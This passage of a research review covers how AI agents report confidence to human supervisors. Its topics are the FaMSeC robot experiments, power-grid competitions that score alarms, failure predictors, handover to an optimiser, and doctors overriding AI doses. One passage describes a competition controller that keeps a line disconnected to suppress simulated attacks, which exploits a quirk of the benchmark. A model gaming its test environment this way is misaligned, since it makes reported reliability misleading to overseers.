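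For the visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the final answers would have been if a simple rule had chosen them. The rule takes the AI's answer if its probability is more than ten points above that of the second most likely answer, and otherwise keeps the student's answer. For the 20 students who saw probabilities, it would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. All of the improvement comes from less disuse, because the rule would have followed 95% of the AI's right answers, while the students followed 76%. It would have corrected only 31% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with the students' 38%.

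## Experiments with people who supervise an agent that reports its confidence

In the experiments described so far, people judged separate answers, and researchers often chose the adviser's confidence scores in advance. In a few other experiments, people supervised a simulated robot that acted over many steps and computed its own confidence. They could let the robot run, take over or cancel the task, which is closer to a control-room operator's job. Most of these robots planned with a known model of their surroundings rather than learning a policy by trial and error.

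### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

Most of this work uses a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, or FaMSeC. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, applied it to an unmanned vehicle that leads a VIP's convoy through a road network while avoiding a pursuer. The fullest account comes from Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, where the vehicle is a doughnut truck and the pursuer a motorcycle gang. Before each trip, a human supervisor decides whether to send the truck. FaMSeC rates five things that could make the trip go wrong:

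| Factor | Question | A reason for a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Does the agent's reward match what the user wants? | The truck misread an instruction |
| Model and data validity | Does the agent's model match what it observes? | The gang moves in ways the model doesn't predict |
| Solver quality | Is the plan about as good as a trusted planner's? | The planner had too little computing time |
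| Outcome assessment | Does the plan lead to acceptable outcomes? | Every road to the destination passes the gang |
| Past experience | How did similar tasks turn out? | The gang caught the truck on this map before |

Israelsen and colleagues work out formulas for solver quality and outcome assessment and only sketch the other three factors. The solver-quality score compares the total rewards from the agent's planner with those from a trusted, usually slower one. A score of 1 means the two are equally good, and scores near 0 mean the agent's planner is much worse. On a map with 13 intersections, planners that searched six to ten steps ahead did about as well as the trusted one. On a map with 45 intersections, planners that searched seven or ten steps ahead did very badly. One that searched a single step ahead did much better, scoring 0.83, possibly because the planners that looked moderately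 far ahead kept hesitating to avoid the gang.

The supervisor needs both the outcome score and the solver-quality score because a poor outcome score can have several causes. In one test, a truck whose planner had stopped too early got the lowest possible outcome score on a map where it would have done well with a finished plan. Without the solver-quality score, the supervisor might have blamed the map for the low score.

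### How outcome assessment works

The agent simulates its policy many times from the starting state and records an outcome $z$ for each run, such as the total reward. The user sets a threshold $z^*$, the worst outcome they would accept. The agent then computes how far its outcomes lie above the threshold on average, counting the bad runs as zero, and how far they lie below it, counting the good runs as zero:

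$$U = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(z - z^*, 0)\big], \qquad L = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(z^* - z, 0)\big]$$

In its simplest form, the score is

$$I_O = \frac{2}{1+e^{-\log(U/L)}} - 1 = \frac{U-L}{U+L}$$

It runs from −1, when every run misses the threshold, to 1, when every run beats it.

Suppose half the runs end at +25 and half at −5, and the threshold is 0. Then $U = 0.5 \times 25 = 12.5$ and $L = 0.5 \times 5 = 2.5$, so the score is $10/15$, or about 0.67. If the user raises the threshold to 10, $U$ and $L$ both become 7.5 and the score falls to 0, although the agent and the task have not changed.

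The score is not a probability of success, so an analyst can't plot it on a reliability diagram. The agent in this example scores 0.67 but misses the threshold of 0 half the time. Another agent that earns 1 in 95% of runs and loses 3.8 in the other 5% gets the same score. An operator who worries mainly about rare, large losses would want to tell these two agents apart.

Israelsen and colleagues describe a variant that counts only how often a run beats the threshold. If a share $p$ of runs beat it, the score is $2p - 1$, which an analyst can convert directly into a stated confidence and check with the Brier score. The variant gives 0 for the first agent and 0.9 for the second. They recommend it for tasks that either succeed or fail, where the size of a gain or loss doesn't matter.

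A low score can also reflect a hard task. In 10,000 simulated runs on one typical map, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through, so the truck's score was negative even though it followed the best possible policy.

### Applying it to learned policies

Outcome assessment requires a simulator, but it works with a policy produced by any method. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, used it for delivery robots that had learned their policies by Q-learning on a map without obstacles. The simulator contained craters, so the robot could report low confidence in a dangerous route even though its learned values did not account for craters.

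An agent without a simulator would have to rely on the return distribution its own network predicts, and Prasad's audit suggests that such predictions can be badly wrong. Israelsen and colleagues also think outcome predictions are much harder to obtain for agents that learn without a model. A learned simulator would avoid some of this difficulty, but Berger and colleagues found that long rollouts in one can drift back towards familiar situations and look too safe.

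The findings about how people responded to the reports probably also apply to robots with learned policies. Participants saw a short verbal report and knew little about how the robot had produced it, so their behaviour shouldn't depend much on whether the robot's policy was planned or learned. However, the accuracy of the report could differ a great deal between the two.

### Driving a robot or letting it drive

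Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. Participants could drive the robot themselves, let it drive, switch between the two at any time, or abort. Hitting a crater ended the task. Debris pushed the robot onto a random neighbouring square, but only when it was driving itself. Participants could see the obstacles near the robot and the areas it had already explored, but the rest of the map was dark.

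Participants started each task with five bonus points. They lost five for failing, three for aborting and 0.1 for every move they made by hand, so 30 such moves lost them as many points as aborting.

Before some tasks, the robot reported very bad, bad, fair, good or very good confidence in reaching the goal. It computed each report by running 100 simulations and applying outcome assessment with a reward threshold of 0. It earned 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for crashing into a crater and lost 1 per move. If a successful run took 30 moves and a crash came after 10, "good" would cover success rates from about 72% to 92%, and "fair" would cover about 49% to 72%. The instructions described "fair" as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations. This description would usually make the robot sound less reliable than it was.

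(The paper prints the formula for the score without the logarithm, and that version can't produce the full range from −1 to 1. The computed reports included both good and bad labels, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.)

All participants did some tasks without a confidence report. For the remaining tasks, some got computed reports and others got labels that the software picked at random. The researchers also varied how the robot drove. For some participants it always followed its planned policy, and for others it chose its move at random half the time.

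**Failures.** Participants failed less often with computed reports than with no report ($p < 0.0001$). Conlon and colleagues call the effect moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their test statistic of 19.8 over 904 tasks implies a V of about 0.15. The test also treats every task as independent, although each person did about eight, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the $p$-value suggests. Participants aborted more often when they saw a report, so some of the avoided failures may have been aborted tasks rather than successes.

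**Trust.** Participants rated the robot's capability and reliability slightly higher when it gave computed reports of its confidence than when it gave none, but neither difference was significant ($p = 0.06$ and $0.25$). Driving quality had a far larger effect, about one standard deviation on both ratings. Conlon and colleagues suggest that participants rated how the robot drove and ignored how well it assessed itself. That seems likely, since the questionnaire asked about performance and the reports didn't change how the robot drove.

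**Control sharing.** To measure reliance, the researchers compared the number of moves by each side:

$$\text{control proportion} = \frac{a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{person}}}{a_{\text{robot}} + a_{\text{person}}}$$

If the robot makes 15 moves and the person 5, the result is 0.5. Participants drove significantly more after "bad" and "very bad" reports than after "good" and "very good" ones. Some still let the robot drive after a "very bad" report, perhaps because they lost points for driving by hand.

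### What the random reports show

The random labels simulate an agent whose confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. An operator might learn to correct for steady overconfidence by reading every label one step lower, but no such rule helps with random labels.

Conlon and colleagues found that people tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate, so a random "very good" could lead to misuse and a random "very bad" to disuse. Because the analysis of failures excludes the random reports, the experiment doesn't establish whether they were worse than no reports. It does show that participants had no reliable way to recognise a useless report, and they had little chance to learn from about four tasks with reports.

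The experiment may also have included an overconfident agent by accident. The paper describes computing the reports from simulations of the planned policy. If the researchers used the same simulations for the robot that moved at random half the time, its reports greatly overstated how well it would drive. The overall result would then mix accurate reports with overconfident ones, so the benefit of accurate reports could be larger than it suggests.

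The benefit may also have come from the robot's extra information, which has little to do with calibration. The robot planned with the whole map, including craters that participants couldn't see, so a "bad" report also indicated that the dark part of the map was dangerous. Conlon and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the additional aborts. A grid operator often has information that the agent lacks, so a similar report might help her less.

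### Approving or cancelling a delivery

Israelsen and colleagues also summarise an experiment in which 255 people recruited online supervised the doughnut truck. Participants looked at a randomly generated map and either approved the delivery or cancelled it. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot if the gang caught the truck and a little if they cancelled. Depending on their group, they saw a verbal report of the outcome score, the solver-quality score, both or neither.

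People who saw both reports completed more deliveries on average than any other group. They also reported slightly higher trust. Israelsen and colleagues take the small size of that increase as a sign that the reports calibrated trust rather than merely inflating it. The questionnaire can't support this conclusion because it doesn't measure how much trust the truck warranted. A better test would compare approvals on maps where the truck usually succeeds with those on maps where it usually fails.

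This experiment separates the decision from driving skill more cleanly than the robot experiment did, because participants could only say yes or no. But they also could not rescue the truck once it had left, whereas a grid operator can usually still act after following a recommendation. In both experiments, the participants were members of the public with a few minutes of training, one simple task and small sums at stake. They had no other alarms to handle and no experience of running the system without help. The results are reasonable evidence that people without expertise use a clear confidence report when they have little other information. Professionals with their own view of the situation may weigh it quite differently.

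### A classifier that asks for help

An agent can also use its confidence to decide when to ask for help. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested this with image classifiers, which don't learn by reinforcement or act over many steps. Eight people took part in each of two rounds, and each person worked with two classifiers that were both right 80% of the time. One classifier took its confidence from the probability it gave to its chosen label, and the other used a second network whose only function was to predict whether the label was right.

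For each of 50 images, the classifier said whether it needed help, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to label the image. The participant then saw the classifier's label and confidence and rated their trust in it so far. These are the first-round averages:

| | Confidence from label probability | Confidence from second network |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels the person let through (of 10) | 4.75 | 2.37 |
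| Right labels the person replaced (of 40) | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Misuse and disuse both fell by at least half with the second network, because it separated right labels from wrong ones much better. When Li and colleagues warned people about an overconfident adviser, misuse fell but disuse rose, because a general warning doesn't show which recommendations are wrong.

Trust was about 34% higher for the classifier with the second network in the first round and about 52% higher in the second round, although the classifiers were equally accurate. In the second round, a model that predicted whether the person would agree to help also replaced the simple threshold for requesting help.

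The results may differ from those of the robot experiment because of the amount of feedback. Warmsley and colleagues' participants worked through 50 images with each classifier, and after each image they saw the classifier's label and could tell whether it had needed help. In the robot experiment, participants saw about four reports, and if they took over after a bad one, they never learned how the robot would have done.

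The samples were very small, so although the differences were large and consistent enough to be statistically significant, their exact size is uncertain. All 16 participants were engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories who had experience with AI. The researchers worked there too, and their colleagues may have guessed which classifier was supposed to be better. The experiment also had no classifier that never asked for help, so it compares good requests with poor ones but doesn't measure how much asking helps compared with never asking.

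The task was also unusually easy for people. The images showed single, clear objects such as ships and horses, and the accuracy figures imply that participants labelled nearly every image correctly when they took over. Asking for help therefore took a little effort and almost always fixed the error. By contrast, an operator facing a rare state on a power grid may be no surer than the agent.

### When the situation changes after the report

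A confidence report made before a task is based on the agent's model of the situation at that moment. If an obstacle appears later, the report stays the same while the chance of success falls. Conlon and colleagues acknowledge in the 2022 paper that such a report can quickly become outdated and lead a person to push the robot past its limits.

Their 2023 paper proposes *event-triggered* reassessment, which works as follows:

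1. Before the task, the agent simulates it, reports its confidence and stores the state it expects at each step.
2. At each step, the agent compares the state it observes with the state it expected.
3. If the observation is too surprising, the agent runs new simulations from the current state and reports a new confidence.

The measure of surprise is the total probability of all observations less likely than the actual one. Suppose the model predicts a line load of 80% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the measured load is 84%. If the forecast is a normal distribution, loads more than 4 points from the prediction have a total probability of 4.6%. With a threshold of 5%, the agent would reassess.

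The researchers tested reassessment without human participants, using the Q-learning robots, which chose among three delivery sites by confidence. Robots that reassessed their confidence made significantly more deliveries than robots that kept their first estimate when the obstacles moved after ten steps, but reassessment made no difference when the obstacles stayed put. In a separate test, confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared. A confidence report from before the task was therefore a poor guide once the situation had changed, and a new report improved decisions.

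Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) tested the method on a real wheeled robot in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*. The average match between the robot's predictions and observations, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.91 when its model was accurate. It fell to 0.60 when the robot drove over sandbags missing from the model and to 0.26 when a box blocked its path, so the check could detect both kinds of surprise.

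After a surprise, the robot can correct its confidence figure only if its new simulations include the cause. In the first simulated tests, the robot could not sense the rough area that slowed it down. For the tests of reassessment, the researchers gave it a sensor that detected the area, and the robot added the area to its model. Without that sensor, it would have noticed that something was wrong but run its new simulations on a map that still showed clear ground, so its new report could have been as overconfident as the old one.

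The check also covers only the quantities the designer chose to monitor, and it can raise false alarms. With a threshold of 5%, a perfect model still fails the check on any one quantity 5% of the time, so over 60 independent checks the chance of at least one false alarm is about 95%. In simulation, the researchers required every position forecast to have a minimum spread of one metre, which should reduce false alarms but makes small deviations harder to detect.

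Each reassessment took about 46 seconds in simulation, compared with 0.003 seconds for the check that triggered it. Until the reassessment finishes, there is good reason to doubt the old confidence estimate. An interface should probably remove that estimate as soon as the check fails and show that a new one is being computed, since participants in the 2022 experiment followed whatever label they saw.

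Nobody has tested event-triggered reassessment in a controlled experiment with operators. In the 2024 work, which Israelsen and colleagues list among studies with human participants, the supervisor was the paper's first author, who completed ten demonstration runs. Each time, a cardboard box blocked the robot, the robot reported "very bad" confidence, and he steered it around the box and handed control back. The robot had already stopped by itself, so even a supervisor without the report would have known that it needed help. A more demanding test would use a robot that keeps moving towards a danger its supervisor can't see.

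## Power-grid simulations of agents that warn before they fail

In the robot experiments, a person read a confidence report before each task. A grid agent may make a decision every five minutes for a week, and no operator could read 2,016 reports. The agent could instead raise an alarm only when it expects to fail. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test of this idea, a competition that attracted 100 participants. Agents scored points for running a simulated grid and for warning of their own failures. No operators took part in the test, which used a single number to represent an operator's attention. The competition was the fourth round of a series that the French grid company RTE began in 2019. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys the methods used in the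 series.

### The attention budget and the alarm score

Each agent operated part of a standard test grid for 24 separate simulated weeks. About once a day, a simulated opponent disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours. Lines that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected automatically, which could overload others. If the grid could no longer supply all the demand, the week ended in failure. At any step, the agent could raise an alarm for one of three areas of the grid.

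Alarms drew on an *attention budget* $\alpha$. Each alarm cost 1, and the budget recovered by 1.5 a day up to a cap of 3:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \alpha_t - 1 & \text{if the agent raises an alarm} \\ \min(3,\ \alpha_t + 1.5/288) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A day has 288 five-minute steps. An agent with a full budget could raise three alarms in a row but then had to wait 16 hours for the next one.

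An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a failure. Marot and colleagues set the ideal at 35 minutes, which would give an operator time to study the problem. A week without failure earned 100 points, a failure with a valid alarm earned up to 100, and a failure without one lost 200. This alarm score made up 30% of the total score, and the cost of operating the grid made up the other 70%.

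The formula that Marot and colleagues print for a valid alarm is linear: the score falls in proportion to the distance from the ideal time. However, the scores in their results table fit a quadratic. For an alarm $d$ steps before the failure,

$$S = 100\left[1 - \left(\frac{d-7}{5}\right)^2\right] \times F$$

where 7 steps is 35 minutes, and $F$ is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 2/3 if it didn't. The simulator's own scoring code, RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, also uses a quadratic, though by default it halves the score for a wrong area.

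For example, the winning agent, xd_silly, raised an alarm 4 steps (20 minutes) before one of its failures but did not get the area right. The time factor is $1 - (3/5)^2 = 0.64$, and two thirds of that gives the 42.7 points in the table. The linear formula would have given 27. These are the best alarms of the two leading agents in all 16 of their failures:

| Time before failure | Failures | Score in the table | Score by the linear formula |
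|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1 | −200 | −200 |
| 45 minutes | 2 | 56 | 40 |
| 40 minutes | 2 | 64 | 54 |
| 35 minutes | 2 | 66.7 and 100 | 67 and 100 |
| 20 minutes | 2 | 42.7 | 27 |
| 15 minutes | 1 | 24 | 13 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | −200 | 0, if the alarm counts |

Six of the seven penalties were for alarms raised exactly ten minutes before the failure. The quadratic score is zero at ten minutes, and RTE's code treats a zero as no alarm. The same alarm raised five minutes earlier would have earned at least 24 points. The agent therefore detected the danger in most of the penalised failures, but too late to avoid the penalty.

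Late alarms often followed an attack on a high-voltage line. Since the attacks came at random times, even a perfectly calibrated agent could not have predicted them half an hour ahead. The −200 penalty therefore applies to some unpredictable failures as well as those the agent should have foreseen.

### How well the best agents warned

The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. xd_silly gave a valid alarm in 5 of its 8 failures, and the runner-up, SupremaciaChina, in 4 of 8. With so few failures, that difference is not evidence that one agent was better at predicting its own failures.

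Only one of the nine valid alarms earned full marks for naming the right area, whereas random guessing among three areas would earn them for three alarms on average. Some of the other eight may have named the right area along with others, because RTE's code also doesn't give full marks to an alarm that names more than one area.

xd_silly looked for sequences of up to four actions and raised an alarm only if none of them was expected to relieve an existing overload. SupremaciaChina reacted to overloads more readily, using fixed rules and a learned model that estimated whether an alarm was appropriate. It spent 10% of the time with less than 1 in its budget, and so unable to warn anyone, compared with 1.5% for xd_silly.

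Marot and colleagues don't report how many alarms were false, but their figures allow an estimate. xd_silly raised 0.63 alarms a day over about 132 simulated days, so it raised roughly 80 alarms and properly warned of five failures. The large majority of the alarms were probably not followed by a failure within the hour, though in some of those cases the agent may have been in real danger and recovered.

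The scoring encourages such alarms. A false alarm doesn't directly lower the score, and the budget stops growing at 3, so an agent with a full budget loses little by warning when the risk is slight. An agent with only one alarm left should save it for a serious risk. An alarm therefore doesn't correspond to any fixed probability of failure, and an operator could not learn to read it as one.

The alarm score also rewards an agent for being good at running the grid. If it is a plain average over the weeks, an agent that completes 20 of 24 and never raises an alarm gets 50 points, almost as many as xd_silly's official 51.9. (The official calculation may differ in some detail, since xd_silly's scores in the results table average 55.4.)

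Marot and colleagues concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet, because both were too imprecise about the time and place of failures and wasted too much of the operator's attention. Some well-timed alarms were partly luck, because in two of the weeks the agents had no budget left for further alarms and would probably have raised more.

### Why a simple rule worked better for an agent that did nothing

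To see what makes warning difficult, Marot and colleagues attached the same alarm rules to two other agents. One never changed the grid, and the other simulated many possible actions and took corrective ones. Both failed in all 24 scenarios, so each had 24 failures to warn about:

| Alarm rule | Valid alarms, agent that did nothing | Valid alarms, agent that acted |
|---|---|---|
| A line is out and another is overloaded | 14 | 10 |
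| The same, or a simulated line loss causes a large overload | 21 | 13 |

The first rule detects a dangerous grid. For an agent that does nothing, a dangerous grid and a coming failure are nearly the same thing, because nobody will relieve the overload. An agent that acts can fix some overloads, so the rule wastes alarms on problems that the agent is about to solve. By the time a real failure approaches, the budget may be empty. (Without a budget, the same mistake would look like confidence collapse, with warnings in many states that the agent can handle.)

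The failures that remain are also harder to recognise. In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) sorted 39,635 failures of three agents on a larger version of the grid into five groups. For an agent that did nothing, 56% of failures were in a group with obvious symptoms. Just before failure, an average of 3.9 lines were out and the most heavily loaded line carried 143% of its limit. Only 12% of the failures of the two agents that acted were in this group. About 60% were in a group in which the agent had rearranged many substations, fewer than one line was out on average, and the most heavily loaded line was at 103%, which leaves much less for a rule based on outages and overloads to detect.

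An agent's confidence has to reflect both the state of the grid and the agent's own policy. As the agent gets better at handling visible problems on the grid, those problems become worse predictors of its failures, so developers may have to rebuild an alarm that worked for an earlier version.

### Alerts about a line that might fail

RTE redefined warnings for the 2023 competition environment. According to RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward*, the agent can raise an alert about a particular line, and the alert counts only if the opponent then attacks that line. The agent no longer has to predict the attack, only whether the grid would survive for an hour after it.

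Some attacks leave no time for a warning afterwards. In 4,057 of the failures in Lehna and colleagues' data, the grid collapsed less than 15 minutes after an attack on one particular line.

The default points are as follows:

| | Blackout within an hour of the attack | No blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | +2 | −1 |
| No alert | −10 | +1 |

If $p$ is the probability of a blackout after the attack, an alert earns $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ on average, and silence earns $-10p + (1-p) = 1 - 11p$. The alert is better when

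$$3p - 1 > 1 - 11p, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{7} \approx 14\%$$

Calibration directly affects the score here. If the real risk is 30% but an overconfident agent estimates 5%, it stays silent and expects to gain points. Its true average is −2.3, compared with −0.1 for an alert. An underconfident agent that estimates 20% when the risk is 5% sends an alert and averages −0.85, compared with 0.45 for staying silent, so its mistake loses fewer points.

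Unlike the 2021 alarm, the alert has a fixed meaning, because the threshold doesn't depend on how many alerts the agent has already raised. But it records only whether the agent's estimate was above or below 14%. Risk estimates of 15% and 90% produce the same alert, so an analyst who wants to check calibration still needs the estimate itself.

### Failure prediction in AI4REALNET

The European project AI4REALNET, which has continued this work since October 2023, partly funded the study by Lehna and colleagues. After sorting the failures, Lehna and colleagues trained classifiers to tell from a snapshot of the grid whether the agent was 5, 15 or 25 minutes from failure or not close to failing. The best model, a collection of decision trees, chose the correct category 82% of the time. It distinguished approaching failures from safe states 87% of the time, and did equally well on data from a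 separate test environment.

The model did worst at 25 minutes, where it still assigned survival an average probability of 38%. Its predictions were much more confident at 5 minutes, but under the 2021 rules a warning that late doesn't count. Sixteen of its 30 most important inputs measured how long a line had been overloaded, so it relied heavily on problems that had already begun. The 30 also included which agent was in control, as expected if some states cause one agent to fail but not another.

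The 87% would not hold in a control room, because half of the test cases were failures. Suppose 1% of the states the model checks precede a failure, and it is wrong 13% of the time on both dangerous and safe states. Out of 10,000 states, it would correctly flag 87 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag 1,287 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only 6% of its warnings would be right. The false-alarm rate in ordinary hours may be lower than 13%, since the safe test states came from times when the lines were heavily loaded.

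The model's probabilities would also need correcting. On data that are half failures, an 80% risk means odds of 4 to 1. If 1% of cases are failures instead, the odds shrink by a factor of 99, and the risk is about 4%. An agent that showed an operator the uncorrected 80% would be badly underconfident. Lehna and colleagues report several measures of accuracy but no calibration error.

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers work up to September 2025, says that graph neural networks, which account for the grid's layout, have since improved failure prediction. It also lists conformal prediction and evidential networks as methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty. Evidential networks try to express how much evidence supports each prediction. The report gives no accuracy figures for any of these methods. Bessa's *AINETUS* presents the project's open-source platform, which groups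 failure prediction and uncertainty estimates under "alarm functions" and connects them to an operator's screen with notifications and suggested actions. The last planned release is in March 2027.

The project's 2026 competition, by contrast, awarded no points for warnings. Operating cost counted for 80% of the score and renewable energy use for 20%. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the five top-ranked entries, which completed 189 of 208 test weeks using optimisation and short simulations, with no learned decision rule.

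They had also tried to predict survival 40 to 200 steps ahead, or about 3 to 17 hours. When they used these predictions to rank the possible actions in a given state, the AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.61, barely better than chance. Predictors that can recognise a grid in trouble may therefore be little help in choosing an action. Ranking actions is harder than Lehna and colleagues' task because the options share the same grid and differ only in the next action, but it is closer to what an operator needs when choosing between recommendations.

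Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller also shows how a confidence figure can be right in a simulator and wrong outside it. In this competition, the opponent cancels an attack if one of the lines it could target in that region is already out of service, so the controller deliberately keeps one such line disconnected in each region. In 764 local runs, it faced 62 attacks, compared with 2,378 when the researchers turned this strategy off. A failure predictor trained on the controller's runs would have almost no examples of sudden outages. Its confidence could match the benchmark's survival rate exactly and still be far too high for a grid where storms can knock out lines even when others are already disconnected.

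### Handing control to an optimiser

An agent can also give up control automatically when its epistemic uncertainty is high. Zhang tested this in the September 2026 study of a distribution network. If the value networks' disagreement about the agent's chosen action reaches a threshold, a conventional optimiser chooses the action instead. The optimiser uses a simplified model of the distribution network to minimise cost for the current time step within the voltage and line limits.

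Zhang set the threshold like this:

1. Take simulated states that played no part in training or in the final test. Zhang used days with artificial changes such as load surges, price spikes and losses of solar power.
2. In each state, compare the agent's long-run reward and its violations of network limits with those of a reference policy. Keep only the states in which the agent does much worse.
3. Measure the disagreement $e_s$ about the agent's action in each of these bad states.
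4. Choose a tolerated share of misses, $\epsilon$, and set the threshold at that quantile:

$$\tau = Q_\epsilon\big(\{e_s : s \text{ is a bad state}\}\big)$$

With 100 bad states and $\epsilon = 10\%$, about 10 fall below the threshold and the optimiser takes over in the other 90. The threshold does not have to be a probability, so this works even if nobody knows how much risk a disagreement of 4 represents.

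At a 10% tolerance, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of test episodes, which removed 94.0% of the agent's excess cost from violating network limits and 90.7% of its shortfall in reward. At 20%, the optimiser took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess violation cost. If each handover lasts a whole episode and fully closes the gap, handing over that share of episodes at random would remove about 61.5% of the excess. Disagreement therefore identified the harmful cases better than chance, which fits its rank correlation of 0.46 with the excess violation cost.

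The handover rate is high because the threshold limits how many bad states the system misses, but not how many good states lie above it. If good and bad states overlap, a system with a low tolerance for misses will hand many good states to the optimiser.

In Zhang's tests, that did little harm to safety because the optimiser was reliable. Handing over more episodes further reduced the violation costs, which suggests that on safety alone the optimiser should always have run. The agent would need other advantages to justify its use, such as its speed or its ability to plan storage over a whole day. If the fallback were a person, the same threshold would require them to step in on most of these test days, though presumably less often in normal conditions.

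The 10% limit applies to bad states similar to those used to set the threshold. It does not cover cases like Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, where the networks' predictions became more alike as they became less accurate. In such a state, the disagreement would stay below the threshold and the agent would keep control.

### What the attention budget leaves out

The 2021 competition comes closest to modelling an operator, but it represents the operator only as a budget in a formula. Marot and colleagues write that a relevant warning can strengthen the relationship between operator and agent, while an irrelevant one weakens it. Their formula omits this effect, since every alarm deducts 1 from the budget whether it is right or wrong. The budget recovers at the same rate after ten false alarms as after ten correct ones, whereas a real operator might have stopped responding.

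The alarms also had no effect on the grid. After a warning, the agent stayed in control until the week ended or the grid failed. The results therefore show whether a warning came in time, but not whether an operator would have believed it or could have prevented the blackout in the 35 minutes available. No operator took part, so the results contain no cases of misuse or disuse.

The same simulators could support an experiment with operators. CORDIS mentions protocols for measuring trust and workload through the project's operator interface, but no results. To count disuse, researchers could rerun the week with the recommendation that the operator rejected, though they would have to replay the outages explicitly. In the 2026 environment, a fixed random seed reproduces the schedule of attacks, but which attacks happen depends on the controller's actions, so the rejected recommendation might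 face different outages from the operator's own plan.

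## Studies of professionals using AI recommendations at work

The 2021 grid competition represented the operator as a budget, and most laboratory results on misuse and disuse come from members of the public. Doctors, pilots and grid engineers usually have their own plan before they see any advice, and years of experience to help them judge that advice. Researchers have studied all three groups, mostly in simulators or with written cases. Professionals saw the actual output of a reinforcement-learning agent in only one of these studies, and that agent gave no confidence figure.

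### Intensive-care doctors and the AI Clinician

The agent in that study, the AI Clinician, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors disagree widely about the best doses. The agent learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. Its developers divided each record into four-hour blocks and grouped the blocks into 750 states, and the agent recommends a pair of doses for each state.

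In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 patient cases each on a computer. The first four were for practice. In each case, the doctors set both doses for the next hour. In some cases they saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw either the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's doses, or the AI Clinician's doses with an explanation.

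The researchers compared these prescriptions with those of doctors who had seen only the data for the same patient. Fluid doses differed by an average of 90 ml per hour when doctors saw the agent's advice, 85 when they also saw an explanation, and 70 when they saw other doctors' doses. Differences in either direction count as positive, so the average would be above zero even if two groups of doctors differed only by chance. The agent's effect was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the 70 ml difference was not (p = 0.872), which suggests that part of the 90 ml is ordinary variation too.

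The study observed doctors' reliance on the advice as well as asking them about it, and the results differed. When asked how likely they were to use such a system, on a scale from 1 to 5, consultants averaged 2.16 and more junior doctors 2.55, yet the advice changed what they prescribed. Doctors who called the explanations useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than the others.

The study can't separate misuse from disuse, because nobody knows which doses were right. It also didn't test calibration, because the doctors saw two numbers with no range or confidence attached. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that the doctors might have followed the advice more closely if it had included an estimate of certainty.

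The explanation could even have been misleading for an unusual patient. The system assigned every patient to the nearest of the 750 states, however distant, and the explanation listed the five features, out of more than 40, on which the patient came closest to the state's average. A patient who matched on those five features but differed sharply on the rest would still have gotten a reassuring list. Listing the five worst matches would have been a better warning that the agent's experience might not apply.

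### How often doctors stopped unsafe doses

When AI advice is clearly dangerous, researchers can judge whether a professional was right to follow it. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the doctor prescribed doses, looked at an AI recommendation and prescribed again. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and two were unsafe because they gave far too much or too little of at least one drug.

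The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves and showed them on a screen that imitated a reinforcement-learning system, so there was no agent whose calibration could be measured. The unsafe advice came with no warning and looked as confident as the safe advice, much as it might with an agent that is overconfident in a rare state.

After each case the doctors said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The percentages in the paper correspond to roughly these counts:

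| | Would stop it | Would let it run |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice (76 cases) | 63 (83%) | 13 (17%) |
| Safe advice (152 cases) | 44 (29%) | 108 (71%) |

Doctors asked for a senior colleague's opinion in about seven of the 13 unsafe cases that they would have let run. In the other six or so (8%), they would have let the unsafe dose go ahead without a second opinion. The paper's abstract gives the rejection rate as 92%, but this figure counts a request for help as a rejection. The 83% figure is the better estimate of what the doctors did by themselves.

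Even the 83% figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary practice. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of "unsafe" may have made these doses easier to catch. A third of all the advice was unsafe, which probably kept the doctors alert. The doctors also knew that nobody had yet tested the system on live patients, and they had no time limit and no other patients to look after.

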